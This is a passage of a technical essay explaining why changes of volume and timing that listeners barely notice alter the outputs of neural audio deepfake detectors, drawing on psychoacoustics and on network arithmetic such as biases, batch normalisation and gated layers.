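# Why changes of volume and timing that leave speech sounding the same alter a neural audio detector's output

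## Sampled audio, neural detectors and the two edits

An audio deepfake detector is a program that estimates whether recorded speech came from a person or a machine. The machine may be a text-to-speech system, which produces a voice from written text, or a voice conversion system, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Researchers call genuine human recordings *bona fide* and artificial ones *spoofed*, because much of the work began as a defence for systems that recognise people by voice, such as those used in telephone banking. Most detectors today are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic steps, grouped into layers, with constants set by training on labelled examples.

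Such a network receives a recording as a list of numbers. Turning the recording down, or starting it slightly later, changes almost every number, although a listener still hears the same person saying the same words. Such an edit changes the output of some detectors a lot and that of others very little. Explaining both outcomes requires knowing what the numbers are and what a detector does with them.

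### From microphone to waveform

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a changing voltage. An analogue-to-digital converter measures that voltage at regular intervals and rounds each result to one of a fixed set of levels. Each rounded result is a *sample*, and the samples in order, x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on, make up the *waveform*. A 16-bit sample can take 65,536 levels. Audio software usually rescales these to run from −1 to 1, with zero for silence.

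Speech detectors usually use audio sampled 16,000 times per second, or 16 kHz. *End-to-end Audio Deepfake Detection from RAW Waveforms* (Di Pierno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2025) describes this rate as a compromise between fidelity and the amount of computation required. A waveform can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz recording keeps nothing above 8 kHz, but speech remains easy to understand without those higher frequencies. Four seconds of speech become 64,000 numbers, each covering a sixteenth of a millisecond.

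The loudness of the speech is represented only by the size of the numbers in the list, and the moment a word begins only by their positions, so no single entry gives either one.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors need an input of fixed length. In *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) set this length at 64,000 samples for RawNet2, a network that works directly on the waveform. They cropped longer recordings and repeated shorter ones to fill that length. Di Pierno and colleagues use 48,000 samples (three seconds) and pad shorter recordings with zeros.

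At the other end the network produces one or two numbers. RawNet2 has two outputs, one for bona fide and one for spoofed, which a final function turns into probabilities; other designs return a single probability. Either way the operator ends up with a *score*, conventionally higher for speech that appears more genuine, and compares it with a *threshold* θ. The system accepts recordings that score above θ and rejects the rest. It can go wrong in two ways:

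- false acceptance rate: FAR(θ) = spoofed recordings scoring above θ ÷ all spoofed recordings
- false rejection rate: FRR(θ) = bona fide recordings scoring at or below θ ÷ all bona fide recordings

Raising the threshold lowers FAR and raises FRR. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) treats the two rates as proxies for security and user convenience. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and most publications report it because it summarizes a detector's accuracy in one number.

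The EER can hide the effect of an edit, however, because evaluators use the correct labels to set a new threshold for each test set. If an edit raised the score of every recording, bona fide and spoofed alike, by the same amount, the threshold would rise with the scores and the EER would stay the same. Yet a system still using a threshold set before the edit would accept more spoofed speech. To address this, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLAD*, a study of how ordinary audio edits affect four published detectors, set each detector's threshold at the EER point on unedited recordings. For most tests, they kept that threshold and reported the FAR after each edit.

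### The ASVspoof 2019 data

Nearly all the older detectors, and many of the newer ones, were trained on the database built for the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting spoofed speech. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes this database. Its *logical access* part covers synthetic and converted speech that reaches the system as a digital signal, with no loudspeaker or room in between. The bona fide speech comes from 107 English speakers, who were recorded for the original corpus in a chamber built to suppress echoes.

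The training set holds 2,580 bona fide and 22,800 spoofed recordings, and the evaluation set 7,355 and 63,882, with different speakers in each. Six spoofing algorithms produced the training examples and thirteen produced the evaluation examples. Eleven of those thirteen are absent from training, so a detector must handle speech from generators it was not trained on. An EER of 1% on the evaluation set means that roughly 640 spoofed recordings are accepted and 74 genuine ones rejected. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, call the collection the canonical benchmark for the field. However, it contains only clean read speech, without telephone coding or compression, so training on it alone does little to prepare a network for other kinds of audio.

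### Three kinds of front end

The *front end* is the first part of a detector and turns the waveform into features that the later layers classify. Detectors differ most in their front ends.

RawNet2 and AASIST, a later network that Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, built on a similar encoder, begin with a bank of filters. Each filter passes one range of frequencies. It slides along the waveform and computes, at every position, a weighted sum of nearby samples:

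v[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + … + h[128]·x[n−128]

The 129 weights h span about 8 milliseconds. Two cut-off frequencies determine them through the sinc function, so a network can learn a whole filter by adjusting two numbers. In RawNet2, Tak and colleagues fixed even those two numbers because the adjustable filters overfitted when trained on only six spoofing algorithms. The layers after the filters still learn. AASIST has 70 such filters and stacks their outputs like the rows of an image. Later layers then compare patterns across frequency and time.

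The older approach computes *spectral features* with a fixed procedure. A program cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame, which gives a spectrogram. To compute linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC), a popular variant, the program sums the energy in evenly spaced bands, takes logarithms and compresses the result. Measuring only the energy discards phase, the position of each wave's peaks and troughs within the frame.

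On ASVspoof 2019, these approaches perform similarly. Jung and colleagues compared AASIST with fourteen published systems, and it had the lowest EER, 0.83%, against 1.14% for the best spectral system. But 0.83% was the best of three training runs, which averaged 1.13%. The earlier comparison by Tak and colleagues is perhaps more informative. A simple LFCC detector had an EER of 3.50% and one version of RawNet2 had 4.66%, but combining them gave 1.14%. The two evidently made different mistakes, which suggests that they rely on different evidence.

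*Pretrained speech models* are now the most common choice. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained *wav2vec 2.0*, a large network, on unlabelled speech by masking about half of the time steps and training it to pick the correct content for each gap from a set that included decoys. The strides of its first seven layers (the number of positions each layer advances between outputs) multiply to 320, so these layers produce one feature vector every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of audio. A transformer, a network that relates every position to every other, then refines the vectors.

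XLS-R is a version of the same design trained on speech in 128 languages, and WavLM is a comparable model. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, replaced AASIST's filter bank with XLS-R and trained the whole system further on ASVspoof 2019. XLS-R's pretraining included no spoofed speech, but with artificially distorted examples added to the further training, the combined system cut errors on the harder 2021 test sets by almost 90% relative to their baseline.

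*When Normality Shifts*, a 2026 paper on detectors that learn without spoofed examples, traces the same path from LFCC through RawNet2 and AASIST to pretrained encoders. In what Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) call the standard recipe in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, a pretrained encoder turns the waveform into T vectors, the program averages them over time, and one linear layer converts the average into probabilities of real and fake. They also tested a newer type of detector, in which an audio encoder feeds a large language model that outputs "real" or "fake".

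Their experiments show how much the front end determines the evidence a detector uses. They removed one frequency band at a time from mixtures of speech and background sound. For fake speech, removing everything below 0.8 kHz harmed the XLS-R detector's performance most, raising its EER from 21% to 33%. For a detector built the same way on Whisper, a speech recognition encoder, removing the top band, above 7.2 kHz, did the most harm. Two such detectors may therefore respond differently to other edits too.

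Systems also prepare the waveform differently. Di Pierno and colleagues divide every recording by its largest absolute sample, and the main version of wav2vec 2.0 rescales its input to zero mean and unit variance. When Tak and colleagues adapted RawNet2, they left out input normalisation because it made detection worse.

### Gain and time shift

A change of volume multiplies every sample by the same factor, the *gain* g:

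y[n] = g · x[n]

Engineers usually state the change in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(g). Wu and colleagues tested two gains, 0.5 (about −6 dB) and 0.1 (−20 dB).

A *time shift* moves every sample d places later:

y[n] = x[n−d]

The formula is incomplete because the first d positions require samples from before the recording began. With the six samples 3, 5, 2, −4, −1, 6 and a shift of two, a *circular* shift moves the last two samples to the front and gives −1, 6, 3, 5, 2, −4. A *zero-filled* shift gives 0, 0, 3, 5, 2, −4. A *re-cropped* shift requires the longer recording that the six samples were cut from, and starts the window two samples earlier. If the two preceding samples were 7 and −2, the result is 7, −2, 3, 5, 2, −4.

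The last four numbers agree in all three cases. The differences at the edge may be trivial for a shift of a few milliseconds, but they grow with d. Wu and colleagues used shifts of 1,600, 16,000 and 32,000 samples (0.1, 1 and 2 seconds) on detectors whose windows last about four seconds. A circular shift of two seconds can put the second half of a sentence before the first. A zero-filled shift of that length can replace half the window with digital silence and push as much speech out at the far end, while a re-cropped one brings in speech that was not in the window before. Results for "time shifts" may therefore depend on the kind and length of shift used.

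A computation f is *invariant* to an edit T if the edit leaves its output the same, f(Tx) = f(x). It is *equivariant* to T if f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is the corresponding change to the output. The sliding filter above is equivariant to both edits. Halving the input halves the output, and delaying the input by d samples delays the output by d samples, except near the ends. Averaging over time, as in the standard recipe, can turn equivariance to shifts into invariance, because an average does not depend on the order of its values.

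Ideally, neither edit would change a detector's score. An operator can tolerate some change, though, because the decision stays the same as long as the score doesn't cross the threshold.

### How far an edit moves a waveform

An edit that nobody notices can still be numerically large. We can treat a waveform x as a vector with length ‖x‖ = √(x[0]² + x[1]² + …) and measure an edit by the distance ‖x − y‖ between the old waveform x and the new waveform y.

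A steady 1 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz repeats every 16 samples. Suppose the window holds a whole number of cycles and the shift is circular, to avoid edge effects. A shift of 8 samples, or half a millisecond, leaves the tone sounding the same but puts a trough wherever there was a peak. The new waveform is y = −x, and its distance from the original is ‖2x‖, twice the length of the original vector. This is the largest distance possible between two waveforms of equal energy.

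Applying a gain of 0.1 to a tone x changes it by a distance of ‖x − 0.1x‖ = 0.9‖x‖. Adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, which a listener would hear as a hiss behind the tone, changes it by 0.1‖x‖, because the noise has a hundredth of the tone's power and so a tenth of its length as a vector.

| Edit to a 1 kHz tone | Distance, as a multiple of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|
| Noise at 20 dB signal-to-noise ratio | 0.10 |
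| Shift of 1 sample (0.06 ms) | 0.39 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Gain of 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Shift of 8 samples (0.5 ms) | 2.00 |
| Shift of 16 samples (1 ms) | 0 |

The distances for shifts follow the formula 2·|sin(πfd/16,000)|, where f is the tone's frequency in hertz and d is the shift in samples. Doubling the shift from 8 samples to 16 reduces the distance from its maximum to zero, because the tone has then moved by exactly one cycle. Speech is less regular than a tone, and once a circular shift is long enough that the samples no longer resemble the ones they replace, the distance settles near √2 (about 1.41) times ‖x‖.

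Distance between samples is therefore a poor guide to what people hear. The hiss is the only edit in the table that adds a new sound, yet it changes the waveform less than a one-sample delay does. The example shows only that we can't count on the edit being numerically small to keep a detector's output stable. It doesn't show that the output must change after a shift or a gain, since a network could in principle discard both, just as spectral energies discard phase.

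### The explanation proposed by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues briefly explain why such edits could mislead a detector without a listener noticing. They argue that people perceive loudness logarithmically and so are not sensitive to linear changes in volume, but the sample values the network receives scale in direct proportion to volume. They also argue that shifting the audio in time does not change the listening experience but does change the positions of the samples, which affects the network.

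The account is plausible, and the arithmetic above supports the part about the input. But it combines a claim about hearing with a claim about networks, and either could be wrong independently of the other. The claim about hearing is too broad, because a two-second shift can change what a listener hears of a sentence. The claim about networks covers only the input, not how the detector turns it into a score. For example, if a detector first divides each recording by its peak, its network receives the same numbers at any volume, apart from rounding.

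The account also does not explain why one edit does more harm than the other, when both change nearly every sample. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, the stronger volume change sharply raised the false acceptance rate of all four published detectors, while time shifts had little effect on any of them.

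## What listeners notice when level or timing changes

For well over a century, hearing researchers have measured what people notice when a sound gets louder or arrives later. Their results let us check the half of Wu and colleagues' explanation that concerns listeners, without running a detector. Wu and colleagues describe their edits as imperceptible but report no listening test. "Imperceptible" is too strong for the two gains they used, although a weaker claim holds. Whether listeners notice a time shift depends on what they can compare the sound with.

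### The smallest audible change of level

A sound's intensity is the power it carries through each unit of area. It grows with the square of the sample values, so a gain g multiplies intensity by g². Suppose a listener hears a sound of intensity I and then a slightly stronger one, I + ΔI. *Weber's law*, a nineteenth-century rule that applies roughly to many senses, puts the smallest noticeable ΔI at a fixed fraction of I:

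ΔI / I = constant

Under Weber's law, ΔI/I is constant, so the smallest noticeable step in decibels, 10 log₁₀(1 + ΔI/I), is the same at every level. If ΔI/I is 0.26, for example, the step is 1 dB.

Weber's law works well for broadband noise, a hiss that contains all frequencies, as *Monaural and interaural intensity discrimination* confirms. It is slightly off for pure tones, because people get better at hearing differences in level as the tone gets stronger. Researchers call this the *near miss* to Weber's law.

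Schacknow and Raab (1973), in *Intensity discrimination of tone bursts and the form of the Weber function*, measured the near miss at four frequencies. Two young adults with normal hearing compared pairs of quarter-second tones, and the experimenters found the difference in level at which about 75% of their decisions were correct. At 1 kHz, the results convert to differences of 1.1 to 1.2 dB for tones 30 dB above the listener's threshold of hearing, and 0.4 to 0.5 dB for tones 70 dB above it. Across all frequencies and levels, the differences range from 0.3 to 2.3 dB. Two listeners are very few, but the usual textbook figure of about 1 dB falls within that range.

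Speech is harder to compare than a steady tone because its level constantly rises and falls. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, played 41 people the same short sentence twice, 375 milliseconds apart, and asked whether the two sounded the same or different. In some pairs, either the first or the second copy was 1 to 4 dB stronger across all frequencies. The median threshold was 2.0 dB, and the middle half of the listeners fell between 1.5 and 2.7 dB. The same researchers had earlier found a threshold of 1.5 dB for steady noise with the spectrum of speech. All the participants had some hearing loss and their median age was 69, but neither age nor degree of loss predicted the threshold for overall level. Younger people with normal hearing would probably do at least as well.

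A gain of 0.5 lowers the level by 6 dB, three times the median threshold for speech. A gain of 0.1 lowers it by 20 dB, ten times that threshold. Nearly anyone who heard the original and the quieter version one after the other would notice either change. A typical listener in that experiment would start to miss the change only when the gain was above roughly 0.8.

Wu and colleagues' appeal to logarithmic loudness does not change this. On a logarithmic scale, a fixed *amount* of extra intensity matters less when the sound is already strong. But a gain is a ratio, and ratios are what such a scale preserves:

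log(g·|x|) = log g + log |x|

Halving every sample lowers the level by 6 dB, whether the speech is a murmur or a shout. If hearing were exactly logarithmic, people would notice that change equally well in both.

Changes are harder to notice in everyday listening than in a laboratory comparison, though. In one experiment in *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications*, eight people compared the levels of two short bursts of noise surrounded by rapidly changing chords. When the chords varied over a wider range of levels, the smallest noticeable difference grew by 38.8% on average. That increase would raise a 2 dB threshold to about 2.8 dB, still well below 6 dB. A longer interval between the two versions probably matters more, because the listener must remember how loud the first was.

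### How much quieter it sounds

The size of a noticeable difference is a separate matter from whether people notice it. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers to the loudness of tones and found that their answers followed a power law:

loudness ∝ I^0.3

With an exponent of 0.3, loudness doubles for every 10 dB increase in level. The *sone* scale uses this rule, defining one sone as the loudness of a 1 kHz tone at 40 dB above the standard reference pressure. The same tone has a loudness of two sones at 50 dB and four at 60 dB. Intensity is proportional to the square of the gain, so a gain g multiplies loudness by about g^0.6. Speech therefore sounds about two thirds as loud at a gain of 0.5 and about a quarter as loud at a gain of 0.1. These figures are averages over listeners who give quite different numbers, and the loudness of very faint sounds falls faster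 than the formula predicts.

The ear's sensitivity also depends on frequency. *Equal-loudness contours* are curves that join tones of different frequencies that people judge equally loud. On the contour that passes through 40 dB at 1 kHz, a 100 Hz tone needs roughly 64 dB, a gap of 24 dB. On the contour through 80 dB, it needs about 92 dB, so the gap is only 12 dB. Turning a whole recording down by the same factor therefore makes its low frequencies lose more loudness than its middle ones, and a deep voice sounds a little thinner.

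The threshold of hearing lies below the lowest contour, near 0 dB at 1 kHz and about 25 dB higher at 100 Hz. Conversational speech reaches a listener at around 60 dB. A gain of 0.1 lowers it to around 40 dB, which is still easy to follow in a quiet room. But the weakest consonants, such as the *f* in "fin", can be 20 to 30 dB below the strongest vowels. In a noisy kitchen they may become inaudible, making "fin" hard to tell from "thin".

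### Why the words and the speaker survive

Most people who receive a recording never hear an earlier version of it. What reaches the ear is the waveform multiplied by two factors, the gain g in the file and a factor k that depends on the volume control, the loudspeaker and the listener's distance from it:

sound at the ear = k · g · x[n]

Listeners hear only the effect of the product k·g, the combined gain of the file and the playback volume. A file with a gain of 0.5 sounds the same as the original if the volume is turned up by 6 dB, apart from equipment noise. Distance also changes the level. In the open air, moving from one metre to two metres from a loudspeaker lowers it by 6 dB, and moving from one metre to ten lowers it by 20 dB. A listener who finds a clip quiet therefore cannot tell whether someone edited the file or set the volume low.

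A change in gain also preserves nearly everything people use to recognise speech, including the pitch of the voice, the rhythm and the relative strength of each frequency. Turning down a shout does not make it sound like a whisper, because whispering produces a different spectrum.

In *Stimulus variability and spoken word recognition* (Sommers, Nygaard and Pisoni, 1994), listeners identified words from lists that either kept one property constant or varied it from word to word. Their scores fell when the talker or speaking rate varied, but not when the overall amplitude did. *An integrated account of the effects of acoustic variability* (Sommers and Barcroft, 2007) also lists amplitude among the kinds of variation that do not affect word identification in a first language.

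There is a similar pattern in memory for words. Bradlow and Nygaard, in *The effect of talker rate and amplitude variation on memory representation*, had people listen to a long list of words and say for each one whether it had occurred before. They recognized repeated words better when the voice or speaking rate was the same as before, but matching the amplitude did not help. Listeners apparently remember who said a word and how fast, but make little use of its amplitude.

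Level can still affect people's opinion of a recording. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer cite earlier studies in which changes of 3 to 4.5 dB were enough to alter ratings of intelligibility, pleasantness or sound quality. A drop of 6 dB might well make someone like a clip less without making them doubt what was said or who said it.

### Timing with and without a reference

Listeners are less likely to notice a delay of the whole clip than a large gain. If a recording starts one second late, they hear the same sounds in the same order with the same spacing. They can detect the delay only from something outside the recording, such as the press of a button or a speaker's lips on a screen.

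The effect of a delay on the frequencies in a sound explains why so little changes. A shift of d samples leaves the strength of every frequency f alone and changes its phase by an angle proportional to f:

phase change = −2πfd / 16,000

Because the angle grows in proportion to frequency, all the components arrive late by the same amount of time, so the wave keeps its shape.

A single ear is somewhat sensitive to phase. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist, concluded that the quality of a musical tone depends on the strengths of its harmonics and not on their relative phases, but later experimenters found exceptions. When several harmonics are too close together for the inner ear to separate, changing their alignment in time changes how their combined strength rises and falls, and the tone may sound rougher or buzzier. A pure delay doesn't change that alignment, so listeners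 can't hear the half-millisecond shift that turned a 1 kHz tone upside down.

People are extremely sensitive to timing when they can compare two sounds, or two parts of a sound. They are most sensitive to differences in timing between the ears, which help them locate a source. Under good conditions, listeners can detect a difference of about 10 microseconds. One sample at 16 kHz lasts 62.5 microseconds, so delaying one channel of a stereo recording by a single sample can shift the apparent position of a voice in headphones, while delaying both channels by a whole second does not.

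In steady noise, people can hear a gap of 2 or 3 milliseconds (32 to 48 samples). A single echo of speech is harder to notice. It usually merges with the original if it follows within about 30 to 50 milliseconds, although it may still colour the sound. Wu and colleagues also tested echoes, with delays of 1,000 and 2,000 samples (62.5 and 125 milliseconds). An echo adds a weaker, delayed copy to the original, giving x[n] + a·x[n−d]. The copy would sound exactly like the original if played alone, but the listener hears reverberation when the two are played together.

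These results suggest that the three kinds of time shift differ in how noticeable they are. Re-cropping can leave the recording unchanged and alter only which four-second stretch the detector reads, so someone who listens to the whole recording hears no edit.

A circular shift leaves speech sounding the same as long as it moves only silence from one end of the clip to the other. Once it moves speech, it creates a join where the original end meets the original beginning. People speak four or five syllables a second, so a shift of a tenth of a second can move half a syllable from the end of the clip to its beginning, perhaps with a click at the join. A two-second shift can swap the halves of a sentence, and even someone who never heard the original can easily hear the join.

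Shifting a recording later and filling the gap with zeros can make the edit audible. Real recordings contain faint room noise even when nobody is talking, so a careful listener with headphones may hear the noise start when the added silence ends. If the shift cuts off any words at the end, it also changes the content.

### Three grades of neutrality

The phrase "sounds the same" covers at least three standards, and an edit can meet one while failing another.

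An edit is *undetectable* if people who hear the original and edited versions side by side do no better than chance at telling which is which. It is *noticeable but irrelevant to the judgement* if they can tell the versions apart but give the same answer to the question, such as who is speaking or whether the speech is genuine. It is *merely intelligible* if they can still make out the words but may answer some other question differently. The second standard requires us to name the judgement, because a long pause in the middle of a sentence has no bearing on which words were said but may well affect whether the speaker seems human.

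The table places the main edits on this scale. Except for the level thresholds, the placements are based on the general findings above, not on listening tests of these edits.

| Edit | What a listener hears | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.95 (−0.4 dB) | No difference in speech | Undetectable |
| Gain of 0.5 (−6 dB) | Quieter beside the original, ordinary alone | Noticeable but irrelevant |
| Gain of 0.1 (−20 dB) | Much quieter; weak consonants may vanish in noise | Noticeable but irrelevant in a quiet room, merely intelligible in noise |
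| Brief fade at each end | Softer start and finish, like ordinary editing | Noticeable but irrelevant |
| Fades that fill the whole clip | Speech that swells and then dies away | Merely intelligible |
| Delay of the whole clip | No difference without an outside reference | Undetectable |
| Circular shift within silent ends | No difference in the speech | Undetectable |
| Circular shift of two seconds | Phrases out of order, with a join | Merely intelligible at best |
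| Silence added before the speech | A later start | Noticeable but irrelevant |
| Silence added inside a sentence | An odd pause | Merely intelligible |

Fades rank lower than constant gains because a listener can compare the first word of a faded clip with the fourth. A clip that is 6 dB quieter throughout offers no such comparison, so the listener can't tell that its level has changed. In the longest fades that Wu and colleagues tested, the level rises from zero over the first half of the clip and falls back to zero over the second. The opening and closing words may then be too faint to catch, in which case the clip is not even fully intelligible.

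The edits Wu and colleagues chose are better described by the middle grade than by the word "imperceptible". They left out pitch shifting and the masking of short stretches or frequency bands because these could sound unnatural or affect recognition of the speaker and the words. They kept volume changes, which had neither problem. A detector whose classification changes after a gain of 0.5 has therefore reacted to an audible difference, but one from which a person could learn nothing about how the speech was made. A changed classification after a two-second circular shift is a much weaker reason to criticize the detector, because a person might also find the result suspicious.

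Listeners' accounts support the distinction between pauses at the edge of a clip and pauses inside it. In a study publicised by the University of Florida (2024), participants judged 20 samples from each of three collections of real and fake speech. One participant cited "very jerky" pausing as a warning sign. Others relied on accent or on the way a voice read a date.

### The VoiceWukong listening study

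For *VoiceWukong*, a benchmark built mainly to test detectors, Yan, Zhao and Wang (2024) also asked 318 people to judge real and synthetic speech after edits that included changes of volume. Of these listeners, 204 answered in English and 114 in Chinese. All had at least an undergraduate education, and their average age was 22.

The fake clips came from 34 speech generators, 19 of which could produce Chinese. Yan and colleagues first removed silence from the ends of every clip and set all clips to the same volume. They then made 38 edited versions of the collection, for a total of 39 subsets including the unedited one. Eighteen versions added noise, nine added fades, and only four simply changed the volume, with gains of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 (−6, −2.5, +1.9 and +3.5 dB). The rest changed the speed or sampling rate, or were recordings of the clips played aloud on a laptop, and no version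 shifted the clips in time.

Each participant listened through headphones to 78 clips, one fake and one real from each subset, and labelled each as human or not human. They could not return to earlier clips while labelling. Afterwards they went back to the fake clips, rated how convincing each one was, and gave the factors behind their judgement, either from a list that included volume and background noise or in their own words. The researchers disqualified anyone who failed an attention check and discarded questionnaires finished in under 25 minutes or over two hours.

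On average, participants labelled 56.69% of the English clips correctly and 77.94% of the Chinese ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the English result is only a little better than chance. When explaining their labels, participants most often mentioned speaking rate, emotion, pauses, breathing and vocal timbre. They seldom mentioned volume, background noise or laughter.

That ranking is weak evidence that listeners notice a change of volume but don't use it to judge whether a clip is fake. Only about one clip in ten had a plain change of volume, so participants would rarely have given volume as a reason even if it had mattered every time. The researchers asked for reasons only about the fake clips, so the ranking leaves out any cases where participants distrusted a genuine speaker for sounding too quiet. People also can't always report what influenced them.

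The accuracy figures have a similar limit. They pool all 39 subsets, so they cannot be used to compare a clip at half amplitude with the same clip at full amplitude. Participants could not make that comparison either, because they heard different sentences in each subset. Even a breakdown by gain would be coarse, because each gain accounts for only 408 English judgements and 228 Chinese ones, which leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. Yan and colleagues had also set the clips to full scale before applying the gains, so at the two gains above 1, an ordinary 16-bit file would have cut off the loudest peaks and added distortion. The largest reduction was 6 dB, which leaves the 20 dB case untested.

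How well people tell real speech from fake also changes over time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) reports 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. They recognised 71.2% of fake clips, nearly the same as the 72.9% in a comparable study from 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of genuine clips as real, down from 72.7%. An experiment to isolate the effect of gain on human judgement would therefore need to test separate groups over the same period, playing them identical clips at different gains with the playback volume fixed.

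## How a change of volume passes through a detector

A detector can't adjust the volume of its input as a listener can, so its first layer receives g·x[n], and the score depends on what the later layers do with the factor g. Many common operations preserve g, and a few cancel it. Problems arise from operations that combine the signal with a constant, because that constant was fitted during training to recordings at their original level.

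### Layers that only rescale

The sliding filter at the front of RawNet2 passes a gain straight through to its output. So does any *convolution*, the general name for a sliding weighted sum, that does not add a constant at the end. Between convolutions, a network applies an *activation function* to each number separately. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive g,

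ReLU(g·z) = g·ReLU(z)

Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, has the same property. So do absolute values, averages and *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring numbers.

If a detector contained nothing else, a gain of g would multiply both of its final outputs, a for bona fide and s for spoofed, by g. If a is larger than s, then g·a is larger than g·s, so a rule that picks the larger output would give the same answer at any volume.

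A rule that compares the probability with a threshold might give a different verdict when the volume changes. The probability depends on the difference a − s, which shrinks with the gain. A difference of −4 means a 2% probability that the speech is bona fide. At a gain of 0.5 the difference is −2 and the probability is 12%, and at a gain of 0.1 the difference is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. An operator who accepts everything above 10% would reject the original and accept both quieter copies, although s is the larger output in all three cases. Thresholds set at the EER point, like those in Wu and colleagues' tests, need not lie at 50%, so even this idealised detector could make new errors. Its EER would stay the same, because multiplying every difference by the same gain leaves the recordings in the same order.

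### Biases and stored averages

Real networks do contain constants. Most layers add a learned number b, called a *bias*, to each weighted sum. The gain shrinks the sum but not the bias:

w·(g·x) + b = g·(w·x) + b

In a network built from ReLUs and biased convolutions, we can take g outside each layer in turn, which gives an exact result for the whole network f:

f(g·x; b₁, b₂, …) = g·f(x; b₁/g, b₂/g, …)

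Halving the amplitude of a recording is therefore equivalent to leaving the recording unchanged and doubling every bias in the network, apart from the factor g in front. A gain of 0.1 corresponds to multiplying every bias by ten. Training adjusted the biases and weights together, so there is no reason to expect the same decision when only the biases change.

*Batch normalisation* adds constants of a similar kind. During training, a network processes recordings in groups called batches. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean μ over the batch, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

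y = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

After training, the layer normally uses averages of μ and σ stored during training instead of measuring them on each batch, so that a recording's score does not depend on the other recordings in its batch. With μ and σ fixed, the layer multiplies its input by γ/σ and adds a bias of β − γμ/σ.

The table shows one unit at three gains. The unit has an input of 2, a stored mean of 1 and a stored standard deviation of 1, with γ set to 1 and β to 0. The last column uses SELU, an activation function that RawNet2-style detectors often use in place of ReLU.

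| Gain | Input | After batch normalisation | After ReLU | After SELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.97 |

Halving the input reduces the unit's output to zero. At a gain of 0.1, the normalised value is well below zero, so a ReLU outputs zero.

A unit's input varies over the recording, so a fairer measure is how often the unit is active. Suppose the input follows an exponential distribution, which is never negative and has equal mean and standard deviation, as in the example. The unit is active when its input exceeds the stored mean, which happens 37% of the time at the original volume, 14% of the time at a gain of 0.5, and about once in 22,000 positions at a gain of 0.1. At a gain of 2, the unit is active 61% of the time.

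The effect on the decision depends on which output the unit contributes to. Suppose it supplies the output for "spoofed" after a ReLU, while the output for "bona fide" is a constant 0.3. At the original level, the "spoofed" output is 1, which exceeds 0.3, so the detector rejects the recording. At half amplitude, it falls to 0 and the detector accepts the recording. If the two outputs were swapped, the same drop from 1 to 0 would make the detector reject genuine speech. Predicting which way a change of volume will move the score therefore requires knowing the trained weights.

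As g approaches zero, the recording approaches a window of zeros, so its score approaches the detector's score for digital silence. Ordinary training on speech is not designed to set that score, so a very quiet recording may get a score that has little to do with its contents.

A network's biases can adjust to the level of its training data, as Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2017) found with music in *A Comparison of Audio Signal Preprocessing Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on about 200,000 tracks to assign 50 tags to clips. In some versions, they standardised each input spectrogram and then multiplied it by 10. The scaling did not affect tagging performance, but the first layer's biases became 3.4 times larger on average in absolute value. They attribute the network's success at both scales to batch normalisation, which adjusted to the new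 scale during training.

The networks in this result were trained and tested at the same scale. The result does not show that a network trained at one scale works at another, and the larger biases suggest that it might not. The factor of 10 was also not always equivalent to a change of volume. In the versions with logarithmic spectrograms, it multiplied decibel values, which stretches the differences between loud and quiet sounds.

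### Curved activations and gates

Even without a bias, some activation functions respond to level because their graphs are curved. SELU multiplies positive inputs by about 1.05, but for negative inputs it follows an exponential curve that levels off near −1.76:

SELU(z) = 1.05·z for z > 0, and 1.76·(eᶻ − 1) for z ≤ 0

An input of −2 gives an output of −1.52. Halving the input to −1 gives −1.11, which is 73% of the original output instead of 50%. Reducing it to −0.2, a gain of 0.1, gives −0.32, which is 21% instead of 10%. The outputs for positive and negative inputs therefore shrink by different factors, and the next weighted sum combines them in new proportions.

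A *gate* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of another signal passes. Networks usually compute it with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 when its input is zero. RawNet2 uses gates in a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a layer that reads features in time order and keeps a running memory h. At each step t, a gate u mixes the old memory with new content c:

h[t] = u·h[t−1] + (1 − u)·c[t]

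Suppose the input to u is 2 at every step. The gate is then 0.88, and 28% of the original memory remains after ten steps. If a gain of 0.5 halves the gate's input, the gate falls to 0.73 and only 4% remains after ten steps. At a gain of 0.1, the gate is 0.55 and about 0.25% remains. Turning the recording down therefore changes how much the final result depends on its earlier parts. A GRU also passes its new content through a curved function, tanh, which adds to the distortion.

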